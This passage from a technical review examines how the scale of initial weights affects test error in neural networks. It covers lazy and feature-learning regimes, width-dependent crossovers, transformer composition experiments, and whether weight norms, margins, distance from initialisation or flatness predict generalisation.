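The lazy regime ends when the effective weights are about as large as α^D, where D is the number of layers. The outputs are then of order α^D, so the loss is roughly e^(−α^D), apart from constants in the exponent. Moroshko and colleagues illustrated this with a two-layer network and three training points. At α = 100, the loss had to fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ before the network left the lazy regime. Even at α = 1, it had to fall to about 10⁻⁴³⁴ before the network got close to the L1 classifier.

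Ordinary training stops at far higher losses, so theorems about the limit of endless training have little bearing on two networks that have just reached 100% training accuracy. Moroshko and colleagues found that at moderate values of α and realistic losses, even these tiny models were usually close to neither the L1 nor the L2 classifier.

Training for longer does not always remove the effect of α either. When several classifiers share the widest L1 margin, α can still affect which one training approaches. In one three-layer example, training from a small α approached a local minimum instead.

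### A slight change of norm can decide the test error

In the worked example, test error changes smoothly with α. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, proved that it can also change abruptly in noiseless linear regression with far more weights than examples. In their setting, a small fraction of the true weights are +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The number of non-zero weights is just below the most that L1 minimisation can recover.

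Their norm is a modified L1 norm. It splits the weight vector w into two parts, s and t, and takes the cheapest split under

N_κ(w) = min over s + t = w of [ ‖s‖₁ + (C/κ) · max|t_i| ],

where C depends only on the numbers of weights and examples. The second part is a cheap way to use many weights of similar size, and raising κ makes it cheaper. As the problem grows, the minimiser recovers the true weights if κ is below 1. If κ is above 1, its error is the same as that of a model that always predicts zero. The fit to the training data is exact in both cases.

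Two solutions with zero training error can therefore minimise nearly the same norm and still have different test errors. However, the theorem applies only to an explicit penalty that Kur and colleagues designed, not to one that arises from an initial scale, and the jump is sharp only in the limit of very large problems.

Kur and colleagues varied the starting weights in experiments on diagonal linear networks with 10,000 weights and 2,000 examples. As the network approached an exact fit, test error improved more with smaller starting weights and with sparser targets, and the effect of initial scale was gradual. They also proved that with noisy labels, the exact L1 fit has a higher test error than a slightly looser one, so a preference for sparse solutions does not by itself make it safe to fit every label.

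### From diagonal networks to ReLU networks

Anguita and colleagues note that training a ReLU network changes the direction of each unit's incoming weights and the size of its weights. The sizes follow the same equations as a diagonal linear network, but the directions have no counterpart there because a diagonal network's features are the input coordinates.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network with balanced layers, squared loss and orthogonal training inputs. As the initial scale α goes to 0, the hidden units switch on one at a time. The loss stays flat, then drops suddenly as a new unit grows and fits all the remaining examples that activate it and whose labels have the same sign as its output. This resembles how a diagonal network learns one coordinate at a time.

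The solution is simple, but not the simplest possible. Fitting four examples with label 1 takes a squared weight norm of 4 with a single unit, but about 5.7 with two units that fit two examples each. A single unit can fit all the positive examples only if it starts out active on every one of them. A random unit is active on each with probability ½, so the network is likely to contain such a unit only if its width grows exponentially with the number of examples. For narrower networks, Town and colleagues proved that the squared norm is, with high probability, at most five times the minimum when all labels have size 1. So even in the limit of tiny initial weights, training these networks only approximately minimises the norm. The theorem does not address test error.

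Woodworth and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10,000 hidden units to fit a few points on a curve, setting the initial function to zero. Small initial weights led to straight lines between the points, while large ones led to smooth curves whose shape depended on the relative scales of the two layers. As in the diagonal model, the benefit of a small initial scale depends on the target, since straight segments suit a target with corners and smooth curves suit a smooth one.

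For deeper networks, Kumar and Haupt call the preference for simple solutions from small initial weights a conjecture, because most proofs cover linear or two-layer networks. It is also unclear what "simple" should mean. In a diagonal network, a sparse solution uses few input coordinates, but few pixels in a photograph matter on their own. An image classifier would instead have to be sparse in features it learns, and the theory does not identify those features in advance.

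Experiments on real images show a change of the expected kind. Woodworth and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying all its standard initial weights by α and tuning the learning rate separately for each α. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and a loss below 10⁻⁵. Test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% of a network whose hidden layer was kept at random values. Because the learning rate was tuned for each α, it is unlikely to explain the difference. But the initial outputs also grew as α², so part of the extra error could come from the initial function surviving training rather than from a change of norm.

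## Experiments on fixed and learned features in larger networks

Large initial weights can raise test error by leaving part of a random initial function in the trained network and by stopping the hidden layers from learning features that suit the task. The MNIST experiment by Woodworth and colleagues changed both effects at once. Other experiments separate them by removing the initial function and then controlling how far the weights must move.

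### Separating the two causes

The experimenter subtracts the untrained network's output and multiplies the difference by a factor α:

F(x) = α[f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)].

To fit a label of size 1, the network's own output f has to change by 1/α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough, so the hidden features stay almost the same, but when α is small, the weights have to change a great deal.

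A network with a single hidden unit, f(x) = uvx, starts with both weights u and v equal to 1 and is trained on the input 1 with target 1. Its predictor on that input is F = α(uv − 1), so training ends when uv = 1 + 1/α, and the two weights stay equal throughout. Each weight grows by 0.5% at α = 100, by 41% at α = 1, and to about ten times its starting value at α = 0.01. The predictor starts at zero in all three cases, so the initial function can't explain any difference between them.

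In this design, α stands in for σ, the initial scale. With very small gradient steps, quadrupling σ in a five-layer network without biases has the same effect as multiplying α by 4⁵ = 1,024, except on the speed of training.

### Convolutional networks

Chizat and colleagues first tested the effect on artificial data labelled by a teacher network with three hidden units. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 50 hidden units on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Test loss rose with the standard deviation of the starting weights, then levelled off at the test loss of the linearised model. Antisymmetric initialisation made the initial function zero, so that function could not have caused this rise. In a two-dimensional version with 15 examples, networks with small and large starting weights both reached near-zero training loss, but only the network with small starting weights found the teacher's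 three directions. However, a teacher with so few units suits a network that learns features.

They then trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, subtracting its initial output and raising α from 1 to 10 million. Test accuracy dropped substantially as α increased, then leveled off. At large α, nearly all the ReLU units were active for the same images before and after training, which suggests that the features had hardly changed.

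Widening the networks did not eliminate the gap. The table compares ordinary training with training at α = 10 million for VGG-11 with eight times the usual number of channels and ResNet-18, a residual network, with seven times.

| Network | Training | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Ordinary | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11 | Lazy | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 99.4 | 91.0 |
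| ResNet-18 | Lazy | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The differences in test accuracy, 28 and 34 points, are much larger than most effects of σ in image classification. But the lazy networks misclassified about 40% of the training images, even though they had enough parameters to fit them all, so the comparison is not at equal training error. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to ill-conditioning, which means gradient descent learns some directions of the linearised model far more slowly than others.

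Fixed features can perform better than this. Chizat and colleagues cite two linear methods with fixed features that reached 82.3% and 84.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. Much of the drop in accuracy in their lazy networks therefore comes from the particular features of a standard architecture at random initialisation and the difficulty of training on them.

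### How the crossover depends on width

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) made the comparison at zero training error in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*. Their main network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of h units each and a smoothed version of ReLU. They randomly split the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST into two groups and trained on 10,000 images. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude and repeated each setting from up to 20 random starts.

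Training continued until the predictor F had the correct sign and a magnitude above 1 on every training image. All the networks therefore classified the whole training set correctly and met the same minimum margin.

Test error changed from one level to another as α increased, and the change came at a smaller α in wider networks. When Geiger and colleagues plotted the rescaled test error against α√h, the curves for different widths coincided. The α at which networks cross over from feature learning to lazy training is therefore proportional to 1/√h, so a network 100 times wider becomes lazy at an α ten times smaller.

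They also measured how much the neural tangent kernel changed during training. At the crossover, the change was about as large as the initial kernel. In the lazy regime, it shrank as 1/(α√h), so a tenfold increase in α√h reduced the change to a tenth.

A fully trained network's kernel, when frozen and used to fit the same data again, gave essentially the same test error as the network itself. The final kernel therefore captured any benefit or harm to test performance from learning features.

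Geiger and colleagues repeated some runs without subtracting the initial output. Leaving it in made no difference when α was about 1 or smaller, but training did not converge when α was much larger. When they did subtract it, the remaining variance between random seeds fell as 1/h in both regimes, the same rate that Kobayashi and colleagues found for linearised networks.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, worked out where the crossover lies when the two layers have different initial scales. They also set the initial function to zero. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of the first and second layers' starting weights, and let κ be σ₁σ₂ times any fixed multiplier on the output. As the width h grows, suppose that κ shrinks as h^(−p) and the ratio σ₂/σ₁ shrinks as h^(−q). They proved that the first layer's weights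 move

- by a vanishing fraction of their initial size if p < 1 or q > p − 1, which is lazy training;
- by an unlimited multiple of their initial size if p > 1 and q < p − 1.

The condition on p reflects whether the network can fit the labels without its weights changing much. Each of the h units contributes about κ to the output, so the initial network can produce at most about hκ = h^(1−p). With 10,000 units, that is 100 for p = 0.5, more than enough for labels of size 1. For p = 1.75 it is only 0.001, so the weights have to grow. The condition on q covers networks whose second layer starts much smaller than the first. The second layer then learns faster and can grow enough to fit the labels while the first layer stays nearly fixed.

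This agrees with the crossover that Geiger and colleagues measured in deeper networks. Their initial weights have standard deviation 1 and their output multiplier is α/√h, so hκ = α√h, which equals 1 when α = 1/√h.

Of the two standard initialisation rules, the He rule gives p = ½ and q = ½ in a very wide two-layer network with one output, which is lazy. The Glorot rule gives p = 1 and q = 0, which is exactly on the boundary, because it also takes the number of output units into account and so makes the first layer's weights smaller as the network widens. To bring a He-initialised network to the boundary by multiplying both layers by a constant c, κ would have to shrink as h^(−3/2) and c as 1/√h, so quadrupling the width would halve the required c. The same σ multiplier can therefore allow a narrow network to learn features but leave a wide one lazy.

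Luo and colleagues tested the predicted boundary on four points of a one-dimensional curve, using networks of 1,000 to 40,000 hidden units, and on MNIST, using networks of up to 250,000. In both cases, the measured boundary was close to the predicted one. On the one-dimensional data, networks with balanced layers fit the points with a jagged curve at p = 0.5, a smooth curve at p = 1 and nearly straight segments at p = 1.75, where the active units had clustered in a few directions.

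The phase diagram shows how far weights move, but not whether the movement lowers test error. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that dividing training into lazy and rich is too coarse to show this, and proposes measuring how well the hidden layers separate the classes.

### When fixed features do better

Geiger and colleagues found that lazy training gave better test performance than feature learning in most of their fully connected networks. This conflicts with the idea that large α hurts test performance only by preventing feature learning, because lazy networks would then always do worse. All the tasks in the table had two groups of classes.

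| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | Lazy |
| Fully connected | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to ten numbers per image | Feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear; best in a narrow range of intermediate α |

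The optimiser does not explain the difference on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks were trained with Adam, and fully connected networks did better in the lazy regime with both Adam and plain gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues also describe a later experiment on MNIST, in which convolutional networks that learned features did better than lazy ones at every training-set size. With n training images, error fell roughly as n^(−1/2) for the feature-learning networks and n^(−1/3) for the lazy ones. At those rates, 100 times as much data would divide the error by 10 and about 4.6 respectively.

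*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini et al., 2022) offers an explanation for the fully connected case. Small starting weights lead a two-layer ReLU network to a sparse solution, with at most about as many active units as training examples. Each active unit puts a kink in the prediction along a whole plane through the input space. A lazy network's prediction is a sum of kernel functions, one per training example. For inputs on a sphere, each of these functions has kinks only at its own example and at the opposite point. In high dimensions, this makes the lazy prediction smoother than the sparse one.

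To see when smoothness helps, Petrini and colleagues calculated how fast the squared test error falls as n^(−β) when the target is a random function on a sphere in d dimensions, with no preferred direction. If the typical squared difference between the target's values at two nearby points grows as their distance to the power 2ν, then

β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for lazy training, and

β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for feature learning.

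For rough targets, 2ν is the smaller term in both formulas, so the error falls equally fast with more data in both regimes. For a very smooth target in 11 dimensions, β is 2.2 for lazy training and 1.3 for feature learning, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 160 with lazy training and 20 with feature learning. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but numerical experiments supported it.

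Photographs resemble the smooth case in that slightly stretching or bending an image rarely changes what it shows, so a good classifier should hardly respond to such changes. Petrini and colleagues found that lazy fully connected networks responded to them less than networks that had learned features. They call this only a plausible reason for the lazy networks' better accuracy, because the evidence is a correlation. Their formulas cover fully connected networks with one hidden layer, so they do not explain why convolution reverses the result.

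Learning features works better than keeping them fixed when the target depends on only a few directions of the input, much as a small α helps diagonal linear networks with sparse targets.

Given these results, large σ probably did not harm fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by preventing feature learning. Woodworth and colleagues left the initial output in place and found that a larger initial scale raised MNIST test error. Geiger and colleagues subtracted the initial output and found that lazy training did better. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the initial function remained in the networks Woodworth and colleagues trained, although the experiments also differed in depth, loss, number of classes and amount of data. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, losing the ability to learn features does appear to be harmful in itself.

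### Fine-tuning and intermediate regimes

The best setting can also lie between the two extremes. Anguita and colleagues studied diagonal linear networks that learn one task and are then fine-tuned on a second. They used two numbers to describe the norm that fine-tuning minimises. The order, between 1 and 2, measures how steeply the penalty on a coordinate grows with its size, where 1 corresponds to the L1 norm and 2 to the squared L2 norm. The pretraining dependence, between −1 and 0, measures how much smaller the penalty is for coordinates that were large in the first task.

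Ideally, the order would be 1, which favours sparse solutions, and the dependence would be −1, which lets the network reuse what it has learned. Anguita and colleagues proved that the order and the dependence must add up to at least 1, so no initialisation can have both values. An intermediate setting provides some of each benefit.

The best compromise depended on how the tasks were related. A smaller first-layer scale helped when the second task needed only some of the first task's features, but when it needed all of them, networks that reused them strongly did best. A very large overall scale removed both advantages, because it produced a lazy network that did not use what it had learned in pretraining.

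To test this on images, Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Multiplying all the initial weights by a larger factor made the fine-tuned networks generalise worse. Shrinking only the earlier layers' initial weights helped, though the benefit did not vary consistently with the scaling factor. During fine-tuning, the hidden representation also became lower-dimensional while staying aligned with the pretrained one, as the theory predicts for the intermediate regime.

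However, the network contained batch normalisation, so part of the effect of σ may come from slower learning, as in the experiments by Liao and colleagues.

### Transformers and unseen combinations

Image experiments usually test a network on new examples of the kind it trained on. A harder test uses a whole region or combination of inputs that was left out of training. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, gave a small network two angles, each encoded by its sine and cosine. The target was 1 if exactly one of the angles lay in a given half of its circle. They left a square region of angles out of training. Networks with small initial weights gave the right outputs in that region, but those with large initial weights did not. The successful networks had learned to ignore the two input values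 that did not matter.

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (here, numbers), and its attention layers move information between positions. Each sequence contained a number x followed by two instructions, along with other numbers that the network had to ignore. Each instruction was to add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8, and the correct output was normally the result of applying both to x in order.

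Of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions, 14 followed this rule in training. Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues changed the training answer for "subtract 2, subtract 8" from x − 10 to x − 6 and left the reverse pair, "subtract 8, subtract 2", out of training. A network that composes the two operations should answer x − 10 on the reverse pair, while one that treats the two orders as the same should answer x − 6.

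The experiments used transformers of different depths, trained on 900,000 sequences. Each layer's initial weights were drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = n^(−γ), where n is the layer's number of inputs, so a larger γ means smaller initial weights. For a layer with 400 inputs, σ is 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and 0.008 at γ = 0.8.

Small initial weights favoured x − 10, the composed answer. Larger ones favoured x − 6, and over part of the range nearly 100% of outputs matched it. In deep networks with very large initial weights, accuracy fell below 90% even on new sequences with instruction pairs seen in training. GPT-2, a standard language-model architecture, showed the same trend when trained from scratch on this task, with results averaged over four runs.

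With γ = 0.5, the initial weights have the usual inverse-square-root dependence on width, so the "large" weights in some of these experiments are close to ordinary ones. A two-layer transformer produced x − 6 with γ = 0.5 and x − 10 with γ = 0.8.

The two-layer networks also differed internally. With larger initial weights, the first attention layer combined the two instructions before the number reached them, and it gave both orders of a pair nearly the same representation. With small initial weights, the first layer brought the number to each instruction separately, and the second combined the results. That requires learning only four operations, whereas treating the two orders as equivalent requires ten mappings, one for each unordered pair. Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network starting from small weights has to build up its capacity gradually and so learns the solution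 that needs less capacity.

A large initial function is a less likely cause here. Layer normalisation rescales the 400 values that enter the output layer to a typical size of 1, and the output weights at γ = 0.5 have a typical size of 0.05, so the initial outputs are only about √400 × 0.05 = 1. But Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues did not subtract these outputs, so their experiment does not rule out this cause.

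The result is better evidence of a preference than of a difference in accuracy, because one of the training pairs breaks the rule and the data therefore do not determine a correct answer for its reverse. The figures use the highest agreement with each answer among nine learning rates for each random seed, so they describe what each σ can produce with a favourable learning rate. Training loss was also not matched.

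They also tested GPT-2 models on three more realistic datasets, but these comparisons changed weight decay along with σ. COGS tests whether a model can interpret sentences with new combinations of familiar words and structures. With 20,000 training examples, both models exceeded 99% accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but the one with small initial weights and strong weight decay did much better on the new combinations. On PrOntoQA, which tests multi-step logical reasoning, the model with γ = 0.7 and a weight decay of 0.1 learned faster and generalised better than one with γ = 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.01. The scale of the initial weights may have contributed to both results, but its effect can't be separated from that of weight decay.

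### Language-model pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The same words can continue in many ways, so the training loss seldom comes near zero, and models can't be compared at zero training error. The closest equivalent is to compare models with different σ at the same training loss, which few studies do. Comparing them after the same number of steps mainly shows which σ trains faster.

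If each passage appears only once in training, the model computes its loss on text it has not yet learned from, so the training loss is already an estimate of the test loss. Two models with equal training loss should then predict new text of the same kind about equally well, whatever their σ. σ could still affect performance on unfamiliar combinations, as in the transformer experiments, or after fine-tuning on a dataset small enough for the model to fit completely. It could also have an effect in pretraining if the model saw the same text many times.

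Width complicates such a comparison further. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* explains that initial scale, learning rate and width together determine whether a very wide network is lazy. A model that learns features at one width may stop doing so if engineers widen it without adjusting its initial scale and learning rate. Simon and colleagues credit µP, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, with helping engineers tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. Under such rules, σ and the learning rate change together, so comparing a small model with a large one does not isolate the effect of σ. Isolating it would require training networks of a single width with several values of σ, tuning the learning rate separately for each value, and evaluating the networks at the same training loss.

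## Whether weight norms, margins, distance and flatness predict the differences

Subtracting the initial function and controlling how far the weights move can show what a large initial scale σ does during training. Other studies test whether a number computed from the trained network predicts its test error. The main candidates are the size of the weights, the margins, the distance the weights have moved, and the flatness of the loss around the final weights. If one of these measures changed with σ at equal training error, and test error changed with that measure, it might explain why initial scale affects test error.

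These candidates can behave differently even in the linear model with two weights. That model starts at (0.5σ, σ), trains on the input (1, 0) with target 1, and ends at (1, σ) with zero training error. The loss is half the squared error. The last column of the table measures its flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter loss.

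| σ | Squared test error | Norm of final weights | Distance moved | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0064 | 1.005 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 3.16 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the norm ranks the three solutions correctly. Its square is 1 + σ² and the test error is 0.64σ², so in this model the norm determines the test error. The distance does not include the second weight, which never moves and causes all of the test error. The Hessian trace does not include that weight either, because the training loss does not depend on it.

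### Bounds that combine norms and margins

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far test error can exceed training error. Bounds based on the number of parameters cannot predict the differences here, because changing σ does not change that number. In 1998 Peter Bartlett proposed using the size of the weights instead. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, identified which norms can limit a network's capacity regardless of how many units it has. Capacity is roughly the largest number of randomly labelled examples that a class of networks can fit.

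Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, state one of the simplest results. For a ReLU network with L layers, capacity is at most proportional to

(1/γ²) · ∏ 4‖W_i‖_F²,

where ‖W_i‖_F is the Frobenius norm of layer i's weights. The margin on an example is the correct class's output minus the largest other output, and γ is a margin that nearly all training examples exceed.

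Weight norms mean little without the margin, γ. Rescaling the weights changes the norms but not the predictions, and under cross-entropy the norms of a fitted network mostly reflect how long training continued. Dividing the norms by the margin solves both problems. For example, doubling one layer's weights multiplies both its squared norm and γ² by four, so their ratio stays the same.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a more refined bound. For ReLU networks, with probability at least 1 − δ, every margin γ satisfies

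true risk ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ(‖X‖R/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

Here n is the number of training examples, ‖X‖ is the square root of their summed squared lengths, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. R is the spectral complexity:

R = ∏‖W_i‖ · [Σ (‖W_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

The spectral norm ‖W_i‖ is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch a vector, and the 2,1 norm is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. M_i is a reference matrix chosen without looking at the data, such as zero or the initial weights.

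These bounds suggest that raising σ worsens test performance at equal training error, unless the margins grow as fast as the norms. In a very wide network, the weights barely change during training, so the product of the layers' norms after training is proportional to σ^L. Squared loss fixes the outputs on the training examples, so the margins stay the same. The simpler capacity formula therefore grows as σ^(2L), as does the squared test error added by the part of the initial function that remains after training.

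The product of norms stops tracking test error at small σ, where test error levels off but the product keeps falling as long as training stays lazy. Under cross-entropy, the outputs also grow with the initial weights, so the ratio of norms to margin may rise much more slowly than the product of norms. A network with a higher bound can still have a lower test error, because the bound is only an upper limit.

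The early experiments on these bounds varied the labels instead of σ. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with correct or random labels, using plain SGD without weight decay. The raw margins looked similar for both, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed this growth. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that four norm-based measures were higher for random labels in a VGG network with zero training error.

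Judged by normalised margins in AlexNet, CIFAR-100 with correct labels was as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although networks can generalise on the first and not on the second. Normalised margins can therefore rank two versions of one dataset correctly and still mislead when comparing different datasets.

### A nearly straight line between training loss and test loss

Liao and colleagues applied the norm-based account to networks that differed in σ or in their pretraining on corrupted labels. They divided each layer's weights by its Frobenius norm, which changes the loss but not the predictions, and plotted test loss against training loss. The two losses had no apparent relationship before this normalisation, but afterwards the points lay almost exactly on a line. For a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the line had slope 0.9642, intercept 0.0844 and R² = 0.9999. Liao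 and colleagues took the small intercept as evidence that a classical generalisation bound is tight once the weights are normalised.

That conclusion is too strong, because normalisation makes the outputs tiny. In a network trained on MNIST, the largest output averaged about 61 before normalisation and 0.027 afterwards. If the correct output is 0.027 and the other nine are zero, the cross-entropy loss is about 2.28, close to the ln 10 ≈ 2.303 that ten equal outputs would give. The normalised training and test losses are therefore close together whether or not the network generalises.

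The networks trained on random labels classified every training image correctly and did no better than chance on test images, yet their normalised training and test losses were also nearly equal. Liao and colleagues reported this as a surprising success of the bound.

For small outputs and k classes, the loss on an example is approximately

ln k − (z_y − z̄),

where z_y is the correct output and z̄ is the mean of all the outputs. Averaging over a dataset gives ln k minus the average lead of the correct output, which is a kind of average normalised margin. The plots therefore compare average margins on training images with average margins on test images.

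This also explains the intercepts. A network whose outputs are all zero has a loss of ln 10 on any ten-class dataset, so a line fitted to networks with tiny outputs should pass close to the point where both losses equal ln 10. If it passed exactly through that point, its intercept would be (1 − slope) × ln 10, which closely matches the reported values.

| Networks | Slope | Reported intercept | (1 − slope) × ln 10 |
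|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training or random labels | 0.9642 | 0.0844 | 0.0824 |
| CIFAR-10, pretraining on corrupted labels | 0.836 | 0.377 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training only | 0.8117 | 0.4333 | 0.4336 |
| MNIST, different σ | 1.0075 | −0.0174 | −0.0173 |

The intercept therefore adds almost no information beyond the slope. The very high R² in the first row is also unsurprising, because Liao and colleagues fitted that line to only two groups of networks, and a line can pass almost perfectly through two tight clusters. For the ordinarily trained networks alone, R² was 0.966.

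The slope is more informative. It is roughly the average lead on test images divided by the average lead on training images. A straight line with this slope means that networks with larger normalised margins on the training images also have larger ones on the test images. Liao and colleagues also found that test loss rose with the product of the layers' norms, whether they varied σ or the pretraining.

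Liao and colleagues folded the rescaling by batch normalisation into the weights before measuring them. This cancels the scale of any normalised layer, so these larger norms in the five-layer network were not simply left over from large initial weights.

The average margin can be useful for ranking networks, but it does not determine the number of mistakes, since large margins on some images can offset negative margins on others. Liao and colleagues found that test error rose approximately monotonically with normalised loss, but acknowledged that they could not prove that it must.

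### Why Frobenius norms mislead across widths

Peleg and Hein object to dividing by Frobenius norms when the networks have different widths. They start from the Lipschitz constant, the most a network's output can change per unit change in its input. If g(x) is the difference between the two class outputs and K is the Lipschitz constant of g, the input must move by at least |g(x)|/K to reach the boundary between the classes. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number does not change this ratio.

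The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute exactly. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on it, and the product of their Frobenius norms is a looser one. For a square layer of m × m random weights, the Frobenius norm is about √m/2 times the spectral norm, or 5 times for m = 100 and 50 times for m = 10,000. A wider network can therefore appear to have smaller normalised margins only because the Frobenius bound is looser for it.

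Peleg and Hein instead divide by the largest gradient of g with respect to the input over all training and test images. This follows the network's actual behaviour more closely, but it can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, so the result is no longer a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary.

Their objection does not affect comparisons that vary only σ in a fixed architecture. In their experiments, the starting weights that gave lower test accuracy also gave worse normalised losses under every normalisation they used. But their one-epoch networks showed that networks with equal normalised loss can differ in accuracy.

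### Distance from initialisation

*Generalization bounds* (2019) gives an intuitive argument that weights that start small tend to end small, because training makes small updates that shrink as the fit improves. The same reasoning suggests measuring how far the weights have moved from their initial values. A wide network's random initial weights already have a large total norm before the network has learned anything from the data.

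In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter cite their earlier finding that the norm of the weights grows at least as fast as the square root of the width, while the weights' distance from initialisation does not grow with width. Distance can therefore help explain why wide networks generalise. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls this distance a key form of implicit bias, but leaves open why training keeps it small and whether that is enough to explain generalisation.

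Distance from initialization predicts test error less well as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a five-layer network with 1,024 units per layer on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST images. They used SGD with a batch size of one and stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, while distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n.

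Two published bounds, including the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew at least as fast as n^0.68 in this experiment. At these rates, 256 times as much data makes test error about 11 times smaller and the bounds about 43 times larger. The mismatch was smaller with larger batches, but the experiment shows that a measure can be reasonable across widths and still rise with dataset size while test error falls.

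Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a more general limit on uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. This method bounds the gap between training and test error for every classifier in a set at once. They constructed examples in which gradient descent generalises well but any two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly useless, even if the set contains only the accurate classifiers that gradient descent finds. The result does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

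The wide-network formula shows how distance depends on σ. We can write the weights as σω, where ω starts from the same random draw at every σ. Under squared loss, the squared distance that ω moves is approximately

(Y/σ^L − f₁)ᵀ K₁⁻¹ (Y/σ^L − f₁).

Y holds the training targets, and f₁ and K₁ are the initial outputs and the kernel matrix on the training inputs at σ = 1. As σ grows, Y/σ^L goes to zero and the distance levels off, while test error keeps rising. In the original weights, the distance is σ times as large, so it eventually grows in proportion to σ. Doubling σ in a five-layer network then doubles the distance but multiplies the typical size of the test errors by 32.

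The formula uses the initial function's values only on the training inputs, where training corrects them. The harm comes from its values on other inputs, which require no movement of the weights. At small σ the relation can reverse, because Y/σ^L becomes large and ω must move further. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization* (2026) reports that smaller initial weights also led to larger movement in a different architecture.

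### Flatness

A solution is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise the training loss. *On the Relationship Between Small Initialization and Flatness in Deep Networks* (2024) reports that smaller initial scales often gave better generalisation and flatter solutions, with a smaller Hessian trace, even though all the scales tested led to zero training error. The study examined this mainly in deep linear networks that recover low-rank matrices, and found a similar pattern in nonlinear classifiers.

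A network with one hidden unit, f(x) = uvx, shows how initial scale can affect flatness. With input 1, target 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)², every solution has uv = 1 and a Hessian trace of u² + v². Gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant. Starting from (u, v) = (0.3, 0), it reaches a solution with trace 2.00, while starting at ten times that scale, from (3, 0), leads to a solution with trace 9.22.

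But both solutions compute f(x) = x, so they have the same test error. This is the standard objection to flatness as an explanation. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes the Hessian but not the function. *Flatness After All?* (2025) cites a 2017 result by Dinh and colleagues that networks can generalise well whatever their Hessian trace. It proposes a smoothed version of the Hessian's rank as a better measure.

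Another problem is that cross-entropy loss gets flatter as positive margins grow. In the two-class case, its second derivative with respect to the margin is about 0.1 at a margin of 2 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20. Scaling up the weights of a fitted network can therefore make its loss much flatter without changing any predicted class.

The experimental results do not all agree either. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) compared networks that reached different test accuracies on CIFAR-10 because their initial functions had different frequencies. Its results for ReLU networks were consistent with the view that flatter solutions generalise better. The LDLT study found that larger initial weights led to a smaller Hessian trace, which indicates a flatter region, the opposite of the 2024 result. The larger weights also led to smaller gradients, which made training harder, so the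 flatter region was not clearly a better place for training to end.

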